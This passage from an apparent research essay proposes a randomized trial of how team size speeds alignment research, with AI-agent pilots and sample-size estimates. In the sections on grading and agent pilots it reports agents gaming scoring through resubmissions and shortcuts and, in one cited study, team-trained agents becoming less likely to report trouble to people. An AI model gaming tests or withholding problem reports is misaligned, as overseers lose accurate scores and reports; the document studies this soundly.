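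In the Avalon experiments, more agents did not always help. Scores on professional tasks rose steadily from 21% for a single agent to 37% for a lead with eight hires, but scores on olympiad proofs peaked at 45% with four hires and fell to 39% with eight. On open-ended research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires fell behind the single agent while they planned, overtook it after about 24 minutes, and finished slightly ahead. Teams with eight hires finished slightly behind the single agent.

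### Whether agents predict human teams

Experiments with copies of one model probably understate what new people would add, because the copies share blind spots and include no rare individuals. The ninth agent in an Avalon team knew only what the first knew, plus what it had read during the task. A ninth person might have trained in another field or might doubt an assumption that everyone else accepts. Tan and colleagues cite research in which groups of identical agents stopped improving as their answers became more alike.

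Other differences make agents look better than people. An agent can read a colleague's entire working record in seconds. In the Avalon teams, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. That is far below what Brooks's law predicts if every pair must keep in touch, and much closer to what it predicts if most communication runs through a lead. Human teams can also work through a lead, but people read one another's notes more slowly, and a recruit may need months of a mentor's time before contributing.

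Agents also have no careers to protect, whereas human researchers compete for jobs, grants and credit, and may hold back an idea until they can publish it. Copies of an agent cannot push one another out of jobs or journals, as the Soviet émigrés seem to have done to some American mathematicians. Every Avalon agent received the same reward for the team's result, and during training the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

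Which of these opposing biases is larger depends on what limits the work. Results from agents will understate how useful extra people are if a project mainly lacks fresh ideas, and overstate it if the project mainly has too much routine work or too few mentors.

Avalon teams can be compared directly, though only roughly, with people. The amount of code the teams wrote grew as the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, while Gote and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.6 for human open-source projects. The Avalon count leaves out the lead agent, so even if every agent including the lead had written the same amount, the exponent would be only about 0.73 rather than 1. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The exponent varied with the task, from 0.31 where agents had to meet a fixed specification to 0.66 where many different approaches could work.

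A better check would give agents a task on which researchers have already tested people at several team sizes. For example, agents could repeat the crisis-mapping experiment with posts about a disaster too recent to be in the models' training data. If speed grew with team size in the same way for agents and people, experimenters could use agents to predict the results of longer tasks, then pay human teams to check one or two sizes. If it grew differently, experimenters could use the difference to estimate how far to correct the results from agents.

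Performance on automatically scored tasks can also differ from progress in a real research organisation. Anthropic can run many copies of its own models, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures did not show AI doubling the company's pace of development for a sustained period. It also concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. These experiments must therefore not measure some of the work that sets the pace, and a λ of 0.5 from benchmark tasks could be too high for the organisation as a whole.

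## A proposed trial that assigns researchers to problems at random

None of the studies so far randomly assigned alignment researchers to groups of different sizes and timed them on alignment problems. The trial proposed here would do that. Its numbers are specific so that people can criticise them.

Defenders and critics of the headcount claim would first agree on a list of problems. Organisers would then rank a pool of researchers and draw lots to assign them to problems alone or in groups of two, four or eight. Members of some groups would work as a team, and members of others would work separately. The time limit would be one month for some and six months for others. The main outcome would be the time a group takes to reach a fixed result, which gives the returns exponent λ.

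### The problems

Each side nominates half of the problems and divides them into steps, each with a test. Both sides label every problem as serial or parallel before anyone starts work. A parallel problem might be to find the planted flaws in twenty models. A serial one might be to define deception in a way that handles a list of known counterexamples, then prove that some training method prevents it, then find the weakest assumptions under which the proof still holds.

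The two sides will disagree about some labels. The main analysis uses only the problems they label the same way, so that nobody can relabel a problem after seeing the result. A quarter of the list comes from ordinary machine learning, such as training a small language model with less computing time. Without those problems, the trial could not show whether alignment is harder to divide than other research.

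Some serial problems will still be unsolved after six months. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a model for these. Its method was developed for disputes that experiments cannot readily settle. Opponents agree in advance on what would count as progress and publish a joint result only once they have achieved it. In the trial, progress could be a proof that one promising definition fails, even if nobody has found a better one.

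### Assigning people

Before the draw, organisers rank everyone in the pool using work samples without names, and divide the ranking into bands of 15. They then split each band at random into groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 people, and give all four groups the same problem. Groups of different sizes therefore have about the same average ability and face equally difficult work.

Random assignment keeps this comparison fair even if the ranking is inaccurate, because it evens out, on average, whatever the ranking misses. A more accurate ranking would mainly reduce the number of researchers the trial needs, by about a fifth if it explained a fifth of the variation in speed.

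Testing the scarcity claim does require a good ranking. For this test, the trial assigns some problems to two bands, with one researcher from the top band competing against eight from a much lower one. If the ranking cannot identify exceptional people, a win for the eight would be weak evidence about whether such people matter. A funder also needs to know the gap between bands to predict what a real expansion would do, because λ in this trial measures the effect of adding people of equal ability, and actual recruits may be weaker or stronger.

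Defenders of the headcount claim could object that researchers grouped at random are unlikely to add to each other's progress. One researcher, drawing on experience in academia, guessed that two competent people have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an approach and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Eight people form 28 pairs, so even at 1 in 200, a random group of eight has only a 13% chance of containing such a pair.

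The trial could instead randomize how many people join a leader. Each leader would name seven acceptable collaborators, and a lottery would decide whether none, one, three or all seven take part. Group size would still be random, but nobody would have to work with a stranger. To keep the comparison fair, the collaborators who are not assigned to the leader must work on other problems.

It is unclear whether self-selected teams would do better than random ones. *Performance, Knowledge Acquisition and Satisfaction in Self-selected Groups* (Düker and Rieber, 2024) found that students in a compulsory university course who picked their own groups did significantly worse on group assignments than students in random groups, although they learned more and were happier. Random assignment spread the most skilled students over more groups, where they also contributed more. Course projects need much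 less shared vision than a research programme does, so the trial should include both self-selected and random teams.

### Money and computing power

The trial uses two sets of groups, or arms, to separate the effect of adding people from the effect of adding computing power. In the first arm, each researcher gets a fixed computing budget, so a group of four has four times the computing power of a lone researcher. In the second, each problem gets the same computing budget however many people work on it. Suppose groups of four are twice as fast as individuals in the first arm and 1.3 times as fast in the second. Then λ is 0.5 for people and computing power together, but 0.19 for people alone.

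AI assistance has to come out of the same budget. A lone researcher in 2026 can direct dozens of agents, so without a limit the trial might compare one person and forty agents with four people and ten agents. Organisers also log the hours that each group takes from mentors and support staff. If a group of eight finishes a month early but uses two months of a senior researcher's time to do it, the field may not have gained anything.

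### Spillovers

Every group keeps its results private until everyone on that problem has finished, so that one group's discoveries do not speed up the groups it is compared with. Researchers who share an office or a supervisor do not work on the same problem.

Secrecy prevents contamination, but it also keeps the trial from measuring one of the main benefits of a larger field, that people use one another's discoveries. A second stage can measure some of that benefit. Organisers give a finished tool to a randomly chosen half of a new set of groups and record how much time it saves them. They then add this saving to the original group's result.

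### Dropouts and grading

Larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving, a pair has a 19% chance of losing at least one member, a group of four 34%, and a group of eight 57%. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) had this problem even though its median session lasted only 46 minutes. Overall, 7.6% of participants dropped out, but the study had to exclude 14% of the human pairs because one partner had not finished.

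The six-month trial counts every group under the size it was randomly assigned, even if members leave. Excluding groups that lose members would leave mostly small groups and unusually harmonious large ones. A reserve from the same band replaces anyone who leaves, and the time the newcomer takes to catch up still counts, as it would in a real organisation.

Experts who grade the work should not know how many people produced it. Every group fills in the same short template, since eight people would otherwise tend to write longer reports than one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the full paper on Anthropic's August experiments, each agent had to describe its method and the reasons for it before seeing any score, and could not change the description afterwards. The same rule would stop people from inventing a rationale for whatever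 happened to work. Graders also guess each group's size, and if they are right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

When scoring is automatic, a large group can submit more attempts than a small one and keep the luckiest. If every method were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 10 attempts would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 80 about 2.4. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Each group in the trial therefore chooses one final result, and the organisers score it again on tests that nobody has used.

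### Predictions that both sides register

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recommended that scientists who disagree do research together instead of trading published critiques. Several teams have tried this, and their experience suggests which questions the trial could settle.

The largest attempt tested two theories of consciousness. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023), about two years before the results. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, while integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed beforehand on what would count as passing or failing. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in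 *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the data from 256 participants showed neither predicted pattern, the organisers declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation.

That outcome seems normal. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. No one from an abandoned collaboration replied, so these were also the successful cases. But 27 of the 29 would do it again, and none thought the research was worse than their usual work.

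The scholars recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, a written agreement to publish whatever the results, and junior researchers with less invested in either theory. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. The headcount trial can adopt all of these measures. If Soares or another prominent defender declined to take part, a less prominent researcher with the same view could represent it, as Isch and colleagues suggest.

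Each side should also register how much every possible result would change its mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and AI experts discussed existential catastrophe for eight weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring them closer together, but even one of the best was likely to close only about 5% of the gap.

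The headcount trial could easily repeat this experience at much greater expense. Before hiring anyone, organisers should ask each side how probable it thinks the serial claim is, and how probable it would think the claim if λ on the serial problems were 0, 0.2 or 0.5. If those probabilities hardly vary with λ, the organisers should change the problems or cancel the trial. The two sides in the AI risk study also cared about mostly different questions, which is a reason to let each side choose half of the problems in this trial.

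### How many people the trial needs

The sample size depends on how much groups of the same size differ. Suppose that the natural logarithm of a group's speed has a standard deviation of 1, so that a group one standard deviation above average is 2.7 times as fast. A rule of thumb gives the number of problems per arm that provides an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

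n = 16 / (λ ln k)²

One arm consists of individuals and the other of groups of k people. With λ = 0.5, going from one researcher to two raises log speed by 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35, so n is 16/0.12, or about 133. Each problem needs one person in the first arm and two in the second, for a total of 399 people.

| Comparison | λ the trial can detect | Problems per arm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with two | 0.5 | 133 | 399 |
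| One with four | 0.5 | 33 | 165 |
| One with eight | 0.5 | 15 | 135 |
| One with four | 0.2 | 208 | 1,040 |
| One with four | 0.15 | 370 | 1,850 |

In this table, trials with larger groups need fewer people in total. The number of problems needed is inversely proportional to the square of the expected difference, which more than offsets the extra people on each problem. Even so, 165 people is over a quarter of the roughly 600 technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 165 people would cost about $4 million for one month and $26 million for six. Using all four group sizes would take about 13 bands, or 195 people, for the same statistical power, but would also give some idea of where the curve flattens.

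A trial of this size could produce good evidence against the headcount claim but could not confirm it. With 165 people, the estimate of λ has a margin of error of about 0.35. An estimate of 0.5 would put λ between 0.15 and 0.85, and the low end of that range is just above the level at which doubling the field saves a tenth of the time. An estimate of zero would be compatible with a λ of 0.2, the published average for other research. Ruling out 0.2 would take more people than the field had in 2025.

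Testing the serial claim properly also requires a large trial, because it means comparing one difference with another. To detect that λ is 0.5 higher on parallel problems than on serial ones, the trial would need four times as many people, or about 670. If organisers could run only one comparison, they should put nearly all the groups on problems that both sides call serial, where their predictions differ most, and include a few parallel problems to check that the trial can detect a speed-up at all.

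These calculations assume that no two groups work on the same problem. In the trial, groups do share problems, which removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. If difficulty accounts for half of the variance, 17 problems and 85 people are enough to compare one researcher with a group of four. But the assumed standard deviation of 1 may be too low. If it were 1.5, every number in the table would more than double.

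The same variation also affects the results of people who work separately. If half of the variance comes from difficulty, the fastest of four independent researchers is typically about twice as fast as the average one, which is the 'speedup that a λ of 0.5 implies for a team of four. A team of four could therefore work twice as fast as one person and still do no better than four people working separately. Without the independent arm, the trial could not reveal this, and the speedup might be wrongly attributed to teamwork.

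Few established researchers would leave their own projects for six months to work on a randomly assigned problem. Fellowship applicants are plentiful and easier to recruit. A trial of applicants would show what ordinary recruits can do, which a funder planning an expansion needs to know, but it would show much less about the leaders Soares had in mind.

### A pilot with AI agents

The full design has 16 versions because it varies four things: whether groups work together or separately, whether computing power is fixed per person or per problem, whether the period is short or long, and whether the problems are serial or parallel. Running one band of 15 people in each version would take 240 people and about $22 million, and would yield only one observation of most conditions.

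The same design could cost far less with agents. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour, including computing power. If short runs lasted four hours and long ones forty, all 16 versions would cost about $116,000, and ten repeats under $1.2 million. The repeats would reduce the margin of error on λ to about 0.1 if the list contained enough different problems. Agents can also start again with no memory of an earlier attempt, so the organisers can reuse each problem.

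Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposed an experiment along these lines, in which larger and larger populations of agents improve the training of a small language model over a fixed period. Trammell warned that progress slows both because extra workers get in one another's way and because the remaining improvements are harder to find. A large group that has already made the easy improvements could therefore look inefficient next to a small group that has not. Starting every group from the same program and comparing how long each takes to reach the same score avoids this problem. Trammell would also repeat the runs with better coordination tools, to see how many more agents can be added before extra ones stop helping.

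Zarov and colleagues compared teams, separate agents and one agent that worked for longer. Their comparison is a good template, but the training should be as fair as the testing. *s³* (2026), another study of cooperating agents, compares its teams with a model trained to work alone on the same budget. Its agents also share only what they choose to put in messages, which is closer to how people work than in Avalon, where agents could see everything their teammates had done.

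Agents make it possible to copy a whole field, which no human trial can do. Organisers could start twenty separate fields, ten with 15 agents and ten with 150, and let the agents within each field share freely. Tools and ideas would then spread as they do in real research, without reaching the comparison group. The organisers would have to read the agents' records closely, because the agents might not report trouble themselves. Zarov and colleagues found that agents trained as teams still refused harmful actions but became less likely to report trouble to people in two of three test scenarios.

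The main constraint on such a pilot would be a shortage of good problems. Wen and colleagues built three sets of test data and worked hard to make them difficult to game. They could use only one for the main search, because agents found ways to do well on the other two without using the weak teacher. On the mathematics questions, for example, the most common answer was often correct. Building dozens of serial alignment problems with trustworthy tests might take longer than running the agents.

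Organisers would then need human groups to calibrate the agents' results. Suppose that agents and people work on the same problems, alone and in groups of four, and λ is 0.6 for agents and 0.4 for people. Organisers could subtract 0.2 from the agents' results for groups of eight and for longer problems, if the difference was similar for serial and parallel work. With 165 people, however, the margin of error on that 0.2 would be about 0.36, so the correction needed could be zero or more than 0.5. The pilot would be more useful for choosing which human comparisons to fund than for replacing them.

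The existing comparison between people and agents does not provide this calibration, because only the agents could revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and incentive to do well. The trial would give people and agents the same chance to revise.

### What each result should change

Both sides could adopt the table below before the trial, or register a different one. It covers all five versions of the headcount claim.

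| Result | Serial | Scarcity | Conformity | Separate paths | Alignment is harder to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of four are twice as fast as individuals on serial problems | Falls for problems of that length | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | No change |
| Teams are much faster on parallel problems but not on serial ones | Rises | No change | No change | No change | No change |
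| The first of several separate researchers finishes far sooner than the average one | Falls slightly | Rises if ability explains who is first | No change | Falls a lot | No change |
| One researcher from the top band beats eight from a much lower band | No change | Rises a lot | No change | No change | No change |
| Teams of eight try fewer approaches than eight separate people, and finish later | No change | No change | Rises a lot | No change | No change |
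| Teams save as much time on alignment as on ordinary machine learning | No change | No change | No change | No change | Falls a lot |
| 165 people show no clear difference between one researcher and four | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | No change | No change |

People would be most likely to misread the last result. Critics of hiring would say it proved them right, but a trial of that size would often produce it even if λ were 0.2 and alignment were no different from other research.

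### A floor that no trial can reach

The strongest objection is that no affordable trial lasts long enough to reveal a serial floor of 25 years. Any problem that a group can finish in six months has a floor of six months at most. If the decisive work is a chain of insights that takes decades, a trial using six-month problems would not measure it, even if those problems are classed as serial.

The objection is right about direct evidence, and the trial might change a defender's mind only slightly. Suppose a defender gives an 80% probability to a 25-year floor, and the trial then finds that teams of four are twice as fast on six-month serial problems. If the defender thought this result had a 60% chance with such a floor and an 80% chance without one, the probability of a floor should fall to 75%.

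Keeping the groups together for longer would help, but ten individuals and ten teams of four working for five years would cost about $75 million in wages and have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a λ of 0.5. It would be much cheaper to follow the problems instead of the people. The groups would publish their work and disband after six months, and an archivist would record when someone solved each unfinished problem. Because the group sizes were assigned at random, the organisers could check ten years later whether problems that began with eight researchers were solved sooner than those that began with one. They would need to reserve some problems for a single group size each. The effect would fade as outsiders began working on the problems, so only a large head start would be detectable.

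Indirect signs could appear earlier. One is how λ changes with problem length. If teams of four were 2.5 times as fast on one-month problems and 1.5 times as fast on six-month problems, λ would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.29, and a defender could reasonably expect it to keep falling. The human arms are too small to measure such a drop reliably, but the agent arms might be large enough. Another sign is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depended on the one before. If that length grows in proportion to the size of the problem, very large problems will have very long floors, but if it levels off, a 25-year floor becomes harder to believe.

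Agents might get through a long chain of reasoning within the trial. If they compressed 25 years of reasoning into three months, an experimenter could see whether a hundred agents finished sooner than one. This works only for reasoning steps. Trammell points out that experiments also contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More hardware lets researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires advances such as faster chips.

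A defender could still reply that nobody can put the missing framework on a list of problems. To address this, the trial could give some groups no problem and ask them to find a question that the list should have contained. Graders who did not know the groups' sizes would judge the questions at the end of the trial and again ten years later, when it might be clearer which questions had mattered.
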